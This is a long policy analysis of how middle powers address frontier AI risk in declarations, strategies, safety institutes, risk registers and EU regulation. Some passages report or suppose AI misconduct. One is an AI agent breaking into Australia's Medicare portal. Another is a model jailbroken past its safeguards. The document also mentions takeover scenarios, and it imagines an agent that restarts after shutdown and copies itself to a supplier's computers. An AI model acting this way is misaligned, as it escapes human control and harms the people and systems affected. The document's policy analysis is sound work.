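Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed the New Delhi text. The Bletchley declaration treats catastrophe as a real possibility, while the New Delhi text doesn't contain the word "risk". This is probably because summit texts mostly reflect what the host wants to discuss and what all the participants will accept. A group that includes Russia, Iran, the United States and Bhutan will agree on less than 28 countries invited by a single government. It's unlikely that all 26 governments that endorsed both texts changed their minds in a little over two years, during which the evidence for the danger grew stronger.

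This makes a signature weaker evidence of what a government thinks about the risk. Kenya signed at both Bletchley and New Delhi, but its signatures don't show whether its ministers were ever worried about losing control of AI, or had stopped worrying by New Delhi.

### Signing abroad, silence at home

A signature shows that someone in the government read and approved the text, so it is possible to look for states that acknowledged the danger in an international declaration and then omitted it from their own strategies. The test is fair only for strategies published after the state signed. Canada's 2017 programme, for example, predates any declaration signed in 2023.

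| State | Signed | Later document |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Seoul ministers, Bletchley | 2025 strategy: silent |
| Canada | Bletchley, all Seoul texts | 2026 strategy: a task on cyber threats, nothing on loss of control |
| Singapore | Bletchley, all Seoul texts | 2023 strategy names loss of control; 2026 update doesn't |
| South Korea | Bletchley, all Seoul texts | Framework Act: duties on developers, no catastrophic risk named |
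| Australia | Bletchley, all Seoul texts | 2025 plan: AGI and synthetic biology |

New Zealand is the clearest case. Its minister signed the Seoul statement on biological weapons and models that evade oversight, but the strategy its government published fourteen months later mentions neither danger.

South Korea's omission is more surprising because it co-chaired the Seoul summit. The drafters of the Framework Act could have used the ministerial statement's agreed wording for two catastrophic risks, but the Act mentions neither. Singapore was franker about frontier model risk in its 2023 strategy than in its 2026 update, the opposite of what one might expect from a country that was learning more about the subject.

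Australia, which signed the same texts as Canada, covered AGI and synthetic biology in its plan, so the gap between what governments sign and what their strategies cover isn't inevitable.

Kenya, Nigeria and Chile also signed both the Bletchley and the Seoul ministerial texts. In its later strategy, Kenya promised an incident channel, which would help with some frontier risks, though the strategy doesn't name them. Denmark didn't sign at Bletchley or Seoul in its own name and was covered only through the EU, so its 2024 strategy on public services doesn't contradict anything the Danish government had itself signed.

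### The Singapore Consensus and the UN dialogue

The Singapore Consensus, first published in 2025, is much more explicit about control than the summit texts that followed Seoul, but no government signed it. Scientists from several countries, including the United States and China, wrote it after a conference hosted by the Singaporean government. They sorted AI safety research into assessing risks, building systems that people can trust, and monitoring systems and intervening after their release, which includes work on how to keep control of a system that resists. Singapore's contribution was to bring rival researchers together. The government did not commit to any of the research by hosting them, although the research fits the country's own spending on evaluation and alignment.

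The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew far more governments than the Bletchley and Seoul summits. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) calls it the first forum on AI governance open to every state under a mandate from the General Assembly, and counts more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports just over 3,000 participants, 163 national delegations and more than 60 ministers. On either count, most of the countries present had taken part in neither summit.

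In June the UN's scientific panel on AI had warned that the technology could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", according to a United Nations timeline. *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the panel's preliminary report, presented on the first day, found that safeguards were not keeping up with capabilities, and that Secretary-General António Guterres listed safety among four priorities, with human rights, capacity and transparency. Guterres also called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying them, according to a co-chair of the session on safety quoted in *Thematic discussion 3*, an automatic transcript published by the United Nations.

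Governments responded mostly on other subjects. EJIL: Talk! compared their statements and found that universal access to AI technology was the only theme they shared. The EU, Australia and Uruguay appealed to human rights law, while Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77, which speaks for developing countries, did not mention human rights. The statements contained very little about where states might meet to stop AI from becoming a danger to peace or security. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) similarly describes the meeting as a discussion of risks from the technological gap between the AI superpowers and everyone else.

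The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which the co-chairs saw governments converging: AI's promise for development, the divides in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. Catastrophic harm and loss of control are not among them. Delegates may still have raised those subjects, since a list of agreements leaves out whatever they disagreed about.

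The Costa Rican co-chair of the session on safety approached the problem from the position of a country with no frontier developer. The co-chair pointed out that American institutions had produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, and argued that whoever has the computing power also has more influence over which risks researchers measure, which tests they accept and which languages they try. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, and 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no meaningful part in the main international discussions.

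Costa Rica proposed achieving "minimal viable interoperability" before the next dialogue, meaning shared terms, comparable classes of risk, compatible incident reports and tests in many languages. A shared form for incident reports might do more good than a warning about catastrophe. If an AI agent broke into computers in Costa Rica and Kenya in the same week, officials would need compatible reports to notice that they were dealing with the same problem.

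Japan's representative, Yoichi Iida, described work already under way to compare the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers with a framework for advanced models from ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc. The two had far more in common than they had gaps, and social or cultural differences explained most of the gaps. Both are voluntary, so aligning them fully would not oblige developers to do anything.

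The next dialogue is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. In October, the president of the General Assembly appointed the ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis as one of the dialogue's two co-chairs, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. A very small state will therefore have some say over whether frontier risk gets more attention the second time.

### Institutes that can measure but not act

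Building an institution is better evidence of concern than signing a declaration, because it costs money and takes specialists away from other work. In Schwab's sample, eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI: the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Switzerland. Of these bodies, only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds.

The other ten can test, publish and advise. Britain's AI Security Institute probably has the most experience, but Schwab and colleagues note that it has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit. If it found that a new model helped novices grow a dangerous virus, it could tell the company, ministers and, if its agreement with the company allowed, the public. It couldn't order the company to delay the release. In the same position, the AI Office could demand documents,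 order changes and impose a fine.

Outside the institutes too, governments have usually built capacity for evaluation first and put off the question of duties. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation in the mapping, 30 assign it to a national authority and 23 set up institutes, toolkits or test programmes without requiring anyone to carry out tests. A Canadian expert told the researchers not to expect a general AI law in Canada because the government's priority is commercialisation. The expert added that Canada's voluntary code carries little weight because the major frontier developers haven't signed it.

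Sometimes a body with no special knowledge of AI has more power than the country's AI institute. Thirteen of Australia's 25 provisions on evaluation come from New South Wales, which can refuse to approve a system for its own agencies, whereas the national institute has no power to refuse approval.

There is a reasonable case for institutes without regulatory powers. Developers are more willing to share an unreleased model with scientists than with a regulator that might fine them, and an institute that lost this cooperation could test models only after their public release. Institutes can also put pressure on companies by publishing their findings. In July 2026, the British institute disclosed that agents under test had acted against real systems and people, and this information reached governments that could not have run such tests themselves. But developers cooperate voluntarily, and they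 are most likely to stop when the results are bad.

The institutes also work together. At the Seoul summit, the leaders of ten countries and the EU declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network", through which institutes might share information about models, monitor incidents and build tests jointly. Members now include the EU, Britain, Japan, Kenya and, at least formally, the United States. The network began as one of "AI safety institutes" but is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Canada's institute took almost the same name after the June strategy promised to expand it. Britain had already replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name.

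The institutes' new names describe quite accurately what they can do, which is measure. The names don't prove that the work has changed, and Britain's institute still studies weapons uplift and the behaviour of autonomous agents. But ministers learn what a body is for partly from its name, and "measurement" makes it easier for a later government to move staff to less awkward subjects, such as how well a chatbot performs in French. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) observes that the network wasn't designed for political action, though its members could use it to coordinate in a crisis.

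### The scramble for Mythos

A crisis of sorts had already come in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company considered it too dangerous for general release and instead gave access to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their own systems first.

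Outside the United States, Anthropic at first shared the model only with Britain, according to the Miami Herald. Britain's AI Security Institute received it and published an evaluation of how it performed in simulated cyberattacks. The institute had no power to demand the model, but it had staff who could use it properly, and its reputation probably helped.

Other governments reacted quickly and with alarm. Canada's finance minister compared the threat to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. The governor of the Bank of England warned that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber-risk world open", and the European Central Bank began asking banks about their defences. By the end of April, India was in talks with Anthropic and the American government about early access to Mythos for Indian companies (Kumar, *India In Talks With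 US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access*, 2026).

Most of these officials treated Mythos as a cybersecurity problem and access to the model as the solution. That made sense as a partial response, because a bank that can't run Mythos on its own software doesn't know which flaws an attacker with a similar model would find. Governments had also seen the damage malware can do in 2017, when a computer worm disrupted hospitals across England and more than 200,000 computers worldwide.

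There is a tension in this response, though, between widening access and preventing misuse. Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) reports that Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, told a conference in April, "We must prevent the misuse of this technology," and added that all relevant institutions should have it "to avoid competitive distortions". Every additional institution with access is another place from which the model could be stolen or misused. A government that takes misuse seriously would want conditions attached to access, such as rules on who may use the model and how they must protect it.

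Some governments did gain access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic expanded its access list from about 50 organisations to about 200. BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* reports that Canada's access came through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of the country's signals intelligence agency. Anthropic offered the EU access after talks, and OpenAI gave the European Commission access to a similar model. In May, Anthropic reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. In early June, Chatham House still described most governments and central banks as having no access.

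The reaction to Mythos counts as serious attention to one frontier risk, large-scale cyberattack, but it had little to do with loss of control. Running Mythos on a bank's payment software shows where the software is weak, but not whether Mythos would obey an instruction to stop.

### The export order of June 2026

Two months later, on 12 June, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend the use of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic withdrew both models, which showed how easily access could disappear. The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026) reports that the company believed officials had acted after learning that users could "jailbreak" Fable 5, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards.

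On 26 June the US government allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). Both models were available again on 1 July. An October 2026 Lawfare article on the affair describes export controls and supposedly voluntary testing as together forming a licensing system in practice.

If Anthropic was right about the reason, this was one of the strongest steps any government has taken against a dangerous capability in a frontier model. It took effect almost immediately and lasted nineteen days. No middle power could have done the same, because none has the developer in its jurisdiction. The EU can order a model off the European market, but it can't stop people elsewhere from using it.

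Commentators outside the United States focused instead on who controls access to AI models. In Canada, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI in the spotlight* (Rieger, 2026) described shockwaves through the technology industry. "Control" here refers to the American government's control over who may use a model, not to whether people can control the model itself. *G7 AI fight moves to who controls frontier model access* (Li, 2026) argued that the G7 debate had moved beyond safety pledges to who can use the most powerful systems and whether governments can switch them off for others.

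These are journalists' judgements, which are weaker evidence than a minister's own words, but they agree with what ministers were saying at the time. In an interview that Crawford and colleagues published on the day of the order, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he wanted like-minded countries to pool their strengths "to compete and have control".

Both readings of the order are reasonable. A Canadian firm that had built its business on Fable 5 would have lost access to the model overnight because of a decision by officials it could not influence. A Canadian worried about cyberattacks might have been glad that somebody had withdrawn a model with broken safeguards. The public reaction does not seem to have addressed this second person's question of whether the models were too dangerous to use, and who outside Washington was in a position to judge.

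### Australia and the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't find out until September. The technology publication Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

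The break-in raised questions about the control of AI as well as cybersecurity. In an ordinary breach the police look for a criminal, but here the intruder was a company's own AI agent, so the Australian government had to ask what the company had let the agent do and why nobody had stopped it. Australia's access to AI was hardly at issue, because the government's complaint was that the agent had got into Australia's system.

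The three-month delay illustrates the lack of a binding duty on developers to report serious incidents, a gap Schwab's team found in every jurisdiction they mapped outside the EU. Australia's safety institute couldn't have compelled OpenAI to report the breach. The title of the Information Age article suggests the government has since been considering a tougher line. If it does legislate, a minor breach of one portal will have done more to change Australian policy than the warnings of catastrophe its ministers signed in 2023 and 2024.

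The EU used the AI Act to respond to that summer's other break-ins by AI agents. The Commission spokesman's September warning about recalling models and the Australian prime minister's remark both came while public concern about human extinction from AI was rising. But both officials were talking about companies answering for particular products, a problem governments already know how to discuss. The EU already had a legal power to use when the incidents happened, while Australia had only its prime minister's disapproval and still had to write its rules.

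## Why frontier risk is usually missing

Governments that leave loss of control and weapons uplift out of a national AI strategy rarely explain why, so readers have to infer the reasons from Cabinet papers, answers to parliamentary questions, intelligence assessments and the arguments of outside analysts. There are eight plausible explanations. Several could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

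| Explanation | What it predicts | Who gives this reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies are plans for growth | Silence in strategies, but not in security documents | Officials |
| The state has no developer to regulate | No legal duties, though texts may still name the risk | Mostly analysts |
| The strategy is too old | Strategies written after 2023 name the risk | Inferred from dates |
| The government lacks expertise | Countries with strong researchers name the risk | Mostly analysts |
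| The government doesn't expect such capable AI | Officials who study the question call the risk remote | Dutch officials; inferred elsewhere |
| The government fears losing access or American goodwill | The most dependent states say least | Inferred, though officials do worry about access |
| Other harms are more urgent | States with the most pressing problems say least | Some officials and advisers |
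| Other documents cover the risk | Risk registers or security assessments name it | A British minister |

### Plans for growth

The clearest official reason is in New Zealand's Cabinet papers, which present the 2025 strategy as a way to get businesses to take up AI. That is the subject of the proposal, *Going for Growth*, from the Office of the Minister of Science, Innovation and Technology. Cabinet's minute of the decision, also titled *Going for Growth* (2025), has the heading "A strategy is needed to unlock AI opportunities". In its one-page summary, MBIE predicts that AI could add NZ$76 billion to GDP by 2038 and notes that 68% of smaller firms had no plans to use it. Officials with that brief would naturally judge a paragraph by whether it encourages firms to invest. Lensen (2025), a critic, reads the strategy the same way, complaining in *New AI strategy is long on ‘economic opportunity’*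 that it tells businesses the country is open for AI use and the government won't get in their way.

Ministers had set this course a year earlier. The New Zealand Cabinet Economic Policy Committee's *Approach and Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records a preference for existing mechanisms over new ones. A Cabinet paper from the same year, quoted in the NZ Herald, recommended further regulation only to unlock innovation or address acute risks. AI help with biological weapons would surely count as an acute risk, but the strategy that followed doesn't mention it.

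Chatham House found that growth was also a common reason for building domestic AI among the middle powers it studied, along with security, better public services, geopolitical advantage and national values. In its view, only the United States and China are trying to dominate the frontier.

But a growth plan can still mention catastrophe. Britain's 2021 strategy and Australia's 2025 plan are both mainly about the economy, and both refer to AGI. These passages are short, and Britain's comes near the end. A strategy's purpose probably determines how much space severe risk gets, but it doesn't force drafters to leave it out.

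A ministry that wants decades of growth from firms' use of AI also has a commercial interest in preventing a critical AI failure. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant helped turn Americans against nuclear power, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota warn in *AI National Security Scenarios* that a critical AI failure could cause a similar rejection of AI.

### No developer at home, or no warning in time

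A state can't license a frontier developer if it doesn't host one. Schwab and colleagues also report the sceptical view that foreign rules and international agreements will do little to restrain American AI development, because Washington treats control over it as a strategic imperative. This helps to explain why most middle powers impose no duties on developers, although the EU and South Korea show that a jurisdiction can impose them without hosting a frontier developer.

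Governments' lack of authority over AI developers doesn't explain why national strategies omit frontier risk, because governments routinely plan for dangers they can't prevent. *Katastrophen und Notlagen Schweiz 2025*, the national risk analysis from Switzerland's civil protection office (BABS), covers 44 hazards, including a volcanic eruption abroad and a meteorite impact. No Swiss law can stop either, but officials can prepare hospitals, power companies and emergency services. They could do the same for a large AI-enabled cyberattack or an engineered epidemic without any authority over the company whose model contributed to it.

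In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written answer to parliament, the minister Kanishka Narayan said that the government would legislate where evidence showed serious gaps. British ministers don't cite a lack of jurisdiction, and this requirement for evidence would apply equally if every frontier developer were British.

Age is a better explanation, at least for early strategies such as Canada's 2017 programme and Singapore's 2019 plan, which do not cover loss of control. Newer texts, however, are not steadily more explicit about frontier risk, as they should be if age were the main cause. Canada, Australia and India have become more explicit, but New Zealand's 2025 strategy does not mention frontier risk, and Singapore's 2026 update is less explicit than its 2023 strategy.

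The best argument for this explanation is that governments wrote nearly all of these documents before the most persuasive evidence appeared, in the disclosures of July 2026. The next round of strategies will be a fairer test.

### What governments know and what they expect

Canada is the case that ignorance explains least well. It has some of the world's leading AI safety researchers, and half its public sees AI as a threat to humanity. Its officials have also considered the most extreme possibilities in some detail. On 26 March 2025 the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and Cabinet, co-hosted a workshop in Ottawa on AI and national security. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, researchers and industry representatives.

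Cass-Beggs and da Mota report a discussion of five scenarios for 2030. In the mildest, AI progress stalls. In another, AI is advanced and mostly obeys its users, but society has become dangerously dependent on it. Two more involve superintelligent systems controlled by either several rivals or a single owner. In the last, "Rogue ASI", nobody can control the superintelligent system and humanity's survival is at risk. The report recommends that governments prepare for human-level or superintelligent AI within five years, and that they prevent anyone from developing such systems until the risk has been found tolerable through a legitimate process.

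These conclusions are the two authors' own, and the participants and the government may not share them. Still, the centre of the Canadian government helped run an exercise on uncontrollable AI more than a year before it published a strategy that never mentions the danger, so expertise and public concern were not enough to get it included.

Singapore, by contrast, is small and depends on foreign models, but its government named loss of control as a risk in 2023 and funds research that could reduce it. New Zealand also had local advice. Well before its 2025 strategy, Boyd and Wilson called for a dedicated policy team on such dangers in *Catastrophic Risk from Rapid Developments in Artificial Intelligence*.

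A more careful version of the expertise argument is that the ministry writing the strategy must itself have the knowledge. Canada's intelligence officials may have understood loss of control well without having much say over a plan for business adoption. The argument is also stronger for many African governments, which often can't afford any specialists. For rich countries, it shows at most that departments didn't share knowledge.

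Some governments may have the facts but not expect AI to advance very far. Leicht argues that middle powers underestimate the scope and speed of AI progress, which he calls the "awareness gap". His main evidence is their reaction to the diffusion framework, a set of export rules for advanced chips that the Biden administration introduced and the Trump administration later rescinded. The rules sorted countries into three tiers. They put India in the second, which threatened its plans for computing power, and split EU members between tiers, which endangered joint European projects. Leicht says that none of this drew a meaningful public reaction, and that only the United Arab Emirates recognised the stakes and bargained effectively for chips.

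Leicht also explains why warnings can backfire. Many European policymakers report that visits from the heads of AI companies made them more suspicious of grand claims, because they thought the visitors were promoting a product. A developer that warns its next model could be dangerous is also saying that the model will be powerful, so officials can easily dismiss the warning as advertising.

*The Awareness Gap* is about access to chips and models, but its argument reasonably extends to catastrophic risk. A minister who doubts that AI will soon do most office work is unlikely to worry about it escaping human control. The evidence is indirect, though, and a government might have ignored the chip rules because it expected Washington to change them, which it later did.

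Part of Leicht's forecast has also turned out to be wrong. He expected that no single piece of news would alert middle powers, but Mythos did so within days, at least to the dangers of cyberattack and of being left without access.

The best direct evidence on what officials expect comes from the Netherlands. In a public assessment, *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* (2024), the country's two intelligence services (AIVD and MIVD) and its counter-terrorism coordinator (NCTV) expect AI to strengthen almost every existing threat to the country, from sabotage to disinformation. They also state that AI will certainly not mean the end of humanity.

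Their reasoning is more cautious than that sentence suggests. They acknowledge that some experts fear AI could take control, especially if systems learn to survive and copy themselves. They write that no system could do so at the time, but they don't rule it out completely, and they mention research in which new models performed relevant tasks. They conclude that the idea is disputed, and that an AI takeover is not a threat to national security for now and is very unlikely ever to become one.

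The Dutch services had considered the danger and judged it remote. That judgement was more likely because they assume that AI is harmless in itself and that the threat lies in how people use it and what those people intend. This assumption works well for a terrorist who uses a chatbot, but it hardly accounts for a system that causes harm nobody intended.

The assessment had some influence, since the Dutch government cites it in a later statement of its AI ambitions. By April 2026 the tone had changed a little. In an answer published by the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate (2026), State Secretary Aerdts agreed with experts that increasingly autonomous AI assistants threaten safety and human control. But the answer's example is users losing track of what their assistants do, which is a product problem and very different from a model that its own developer can't shut down.

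### Fear of losing access, and more urgent harms

Officials openly say that they want access to the best models. The Dutch government's 2026 international AI strategy sets three tasks: stronger competitiveness, more sovereignty and responsible use. It treats access to the most advanced models as part of sovereignty. But it lists safety alongside access and does not suggest that the Netherlands must keep quiet about safety to get access.

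The theory that strategies omit frontier risk to avoid offending Washington doesn't fit well with what governments have done. Singapore depends on American models but still discusses their risks. Britain has done more than any other middle power to test dangerous models, and it was the first foreign government to receive Mythos. The EU was sending American companies demands for information within months of being offered access to their models. No official in the countries examined here has given this reason for an omission, but officials would be unlikely to put it in writing even if it were true, so governments' actions are better evidence.

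Fear of American displeasure more plausibly explains why governments avoid imposing legal duties than why their strategies omit frontier risk. A compulsory test could delay an American company's product, while a sentence about biological weapons in a strategy does not harm the company.

This explanation is also hard to reconcile with the awareness gap. A government that doesn't realise how capable AI will become has no reason to be very afraid of losing access to it. Both could be true at different times, if governments were complacent before Mythos and anxious afterwards, but most of the strategies date from before Mythos.

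Other governments may have more urgent problems. An adviser on Kenya's AI policy has argued for addressing harms from deployment first, and Schwab and colleagues observe that many governments care more about getting a fair share of AI's benefits than about its risks. The Dutch services likewise expect deliberate misuse of AI to cause most of the trouble in the next few years.

These are good reasons to give frontier risk less money and fewer pages. They are weaker reasons to omit it, since a sentence on it would take almost nothing away from work on bias or jobs. Whether a strategy omits frontier risk also does not depend closely on the country's wealth. Kenya's strategy includes a plan for reporting AI incidents, while New Zealand, a much richer country, does not mention frontier risk in its strategy.

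### What the risk registers contain

Frontier risk may be missing from AI strategies because security officials deal with it elsewhere. The obvious place to check is national risk registers, where governments list the emergencies they prepare for, usually with estimates of each one's likelihood and impact.

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of an internal assessment that Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes as classified. Defence Online (2026) reports that the July edition added seven risks, including cyberattacks on water, data and police systems, as AI makes such attacks more common and sophisticated. In the water scenario, an attacker destroys a company's control systems, and recovery could take several months.

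A parliamentary question in February asked whether the new edition of the risk register would include loss of control over AI. In the reply, the UK Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Dan Jarvis did not commit to including it. He explained that the 2025 register treated AI as a chronic risk, meaning a medium- or long-term challenge. He added that the science department keeps a separate AI risk register, which does include loss-of-control scenarios.

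This is the strongest official support for the idea that other documents cover the danger. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, the main public document on such long-term challenges, supports that idea only in part. Its AI chapter focuses explicitly on frontier models and covers bias, job losses, fraud, cyberattack and the possible design of biological weapons, but not loss of control. The scenarios are therefore in the science department's register, and Jarvis gave no details of them.

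Whether a risk is classed as acute or chronic matters because officials prepare for an acute risk as an emergency, with a scenario and a response. If an AI agent spread through public networks over a weekend, departments would need a plan already in place. Asked in another question how the government coordinates its preparations for loss of control, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology pointed to its institute's research and to grants of up to £27 million for work on alignment, but named no mechanism for coordination. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has warned of autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control", according to the House of Lords Library.

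*New Zealand's National Risk Register*, published by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, lists 28 risks. One is disruption from emerging technologies, including AI that automates cyberattacks or spreads disinformation, and malicious uses of biotechnology. The department is also responsible for coordinating the response to this risk. The register doesn't connect the misuse of biotechnology to AI or mention loss of control.

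Other parts of New Zealand's government show the same pattern. In April 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre warned that frontier models would help attackers find and exploit software flaws faster, according to Digital Watch's *Frontier AI changes cyber risk calculations, New Zealand warns*. But the government's 2025 draft of a long-term briefing on hazards concentrated on earthquakes, volcanoes and storms. Wilson, Kerr and Boyd criticised the draft in *New government document on hazards* for neglecting catastrophes caused by AI.

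None of the 44 hazards in Switzerland's risk analysis is an AI hazard. BABS mentions AI only in its outlook, where it notes that combining AI with robotics and biotechnology brings both opportunities and considerable risks. AI was most likely left out because of timing, since BABS published its catalogue of hazards in 2023 and revises the full analysis every five years, although it can add new dangers in between. Neither rarity nor a lack of data can explain the omission, because the analysis includes a nuclear accident that experts expect about once in 830,000 years, and officials relied on expert estimates for a solar storm and a radioactive "dirty bomb".

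The Swiss analysis also shows how a risk register can include an older danger, such as biological attack, but underestimate it by missing AI's effect. Officials lowered the plausibility they assigned to an attack with bacteria because anthrax has become much harder to obtain or produce, which makes an attack more expensive and complicated. CBRN uplift from AI would make such an attack easier, and therefore more plausible.

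In all four countries, then, the explanation works much better for cyberattack than for loss of control, and fairly well for weapons. Cyberattack and weapons have had their own agencies and budgets for decades, and many of the defences work whether or not AI was involved. Britain is spending £1.83 billion on a network of biosecurity centres, which would help against an engineered virus whether a person or an AI designed it. Loss of control has no such long-established agencies or budgets. The Dutch services mention it only to call it very unlikely, and Britain has put it in a departmental register.

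Secret plans may fill some of the gap. Britain, for example, is revising its classified "War Books", which tell departments how to respond to direct threats and were last updated in 2004. But an appeal to secret documents can excuse any omission, so it deserves little weight unless someone in government confirms that the documents cover the risk. Jarvis confirmed this for Britain, but there is no comparable confirmation for the other three countries.

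### Does silence in a strategy matter?

For cyberattack, the omission often doesn't matter much. A New Zealand company that never reads the AI strategy can still get a warning about frontier models from the National Cyber Security Centre, and it will probably trust that warning more. British scientists test models for weapons uplift whether or not the latest growth plan covers the subject in detail. A government could sensibly limit its AI strategy to the economy and put every severe danger in a security document.

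That division of labour works only if the security document exists and reaches the people who need it. Suppose an AI agent at an electricity company keeps restarting after engineers shut it down, and copies of it appear on a supplier's computers. The company would need to know which agency to call, and that agency would need authority to coordinate with others. The company can't learn anything from a scenario in a restricted register, but it could from an AI strategy, because businesses and public bodies read those.

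Leaving frontier risk out of a national strategy can also affect what officials prepare for. Departments use the strategy to justify budgets and recruitment, so a team that wants to rehearse a loss-of-control incident will find it harder to get money if the strategy never mentions one. But mentioning the risk is not enough by itself, as Singapore's 2023 strategy showed. Making one agency responsible for such incidents would help more, and the instruction to do so could appear in a risk register just as well as in an AI strategy.

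## Rules, testing and verification as roles for non-frontier states

A government that names an agency for AI emergencies is preparing to cope with a dangerous model built elsewhere. Several proposals go further and would have non-frontier states use market rules, independent testing and international agreements to make such models less likely to be built or to reach the public. Nearly all of these proposals depend on the cooperation of American or Chinese developers or their governments.

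### Do European rules change models everywhere?

The EU's rules apply to developers that sell in Europe. Whether they also protect people in Kenya or Canada depends on the "Brussels effect". Companies that want to sell in Europe sometimes follow an EU rule worldwide because a second version of the product would cost more than it saves. Other governments may also copy the rule into their own law. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), published months before ChatGPT, predicted that large American companies would follow EU rules worldwide, particularly for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. The EU has since postponed the rules for those systems.

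Schwab and colleagues report two opposing arguments about whether companies will apply EU standards for general-purpose models outside Europe. Iradukunda, of the African research group ILINA Program, argued in October 2025 that a company that signs the EU's Code of Practice will meet its standard everywhere, because the Code's safety measures all apply to the model itself and customising a model for each market is expensive. In April 2026 Christoph argued in AI Policy Bulletin that companies can divide AI compliance by market more easily than they could divide privacy compliance. To comply with the GDPR, Europe's privacy law, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process data, and then had no reason to keep a weaker set for other countries. An AI company can train one model, give European customers full risk assessments, and give everyone else the legal minimum.

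The two arguments are closer than they look, because Christoph makes an exception for frontier models. Rules on reducing risk could force changes to those models themselves, if regulators specify the rules early enough. The reach of EU law then depends on how a company chooses to comply. If tests showed that a new model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus, the developer would have several options:

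| Developer's response | Would people outside Europe benefit? |
|---|---|
| Remove the dangerous knowledge during training | Yes, unless the company trains a second model |
| Protect the model's files from theft | Yes |
| Filter questions and answers in the European service | No, since the filter can stay off elsewhere |
| Write a detailed risk report for the AI Office | Only if the report leads to a change in the model |
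| Postpone the European release | No |

A company that cares about its reputation might well use the filter everywhere, but EU law wouldn't be the reason.

Iradukunda's argument also applies only to companies that sign the Code. Meta refused, and its chief global affairs officer complained that the Code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) explains that the Act still binds companies that don't sign. But the Act's wording is much more general than the Code's, so it is harder to say what Meta would have to change.

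There is less evidence that governments are copying the Act. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think-tank CEPA, reports that Peru has laws that echo it and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar ones. Neither draft had become law by July 2026. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) also finds the effect less apparent than it was for e-commerce and social media. In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Crum (2025) thinks the Act's influence abroad looks more like "experimentalist governance", in which governments try different rules for similar aims and learn from the results.

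South Korea's threshold for extra duties is 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU's. The model must also be state of the art and meet a test of severity. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would normally face extra duties in the EU but not in South Korea.

Some governments may already be counting on the Brussels effect. Schwab and colleagues report that an expert reviewer attributed Switzerland's lack of rules on general-purpose AI to reliance on the AI Act's reach beyond the EU. But the Swiss government doesn't receive the developer's risk report and can't order a correction if the EU's AI Office misses something.

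### Leicht's case against regulating from outside

*From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) argues that the Code's success depends on the political will and institutional capacity to enforce it. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, doubts that the political will can last. Writing in January 2026, Leicht called the Code's safety chapter a very effective tool for implementing the Act, but predicted that a frontier developer that found a rule too burdensome would ask the American government for help and use its own economic weight to get round it. Leicht also questioned whether Europe's transparency rules add enough to California's SB 53 to justify the effort.

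Part of Leicht's argument is that using a consumer market to regulate foreign companies works best the first time a country tries it, while few people are watching. Mid-level officials settle the details, companies build compliance departments, and by the time politicians object, the law is hard to remove. The GDPR may have succeeded this way. By contrast, voters and heads of government already care about AI, and Washington closely watches who regulates US technology companies.

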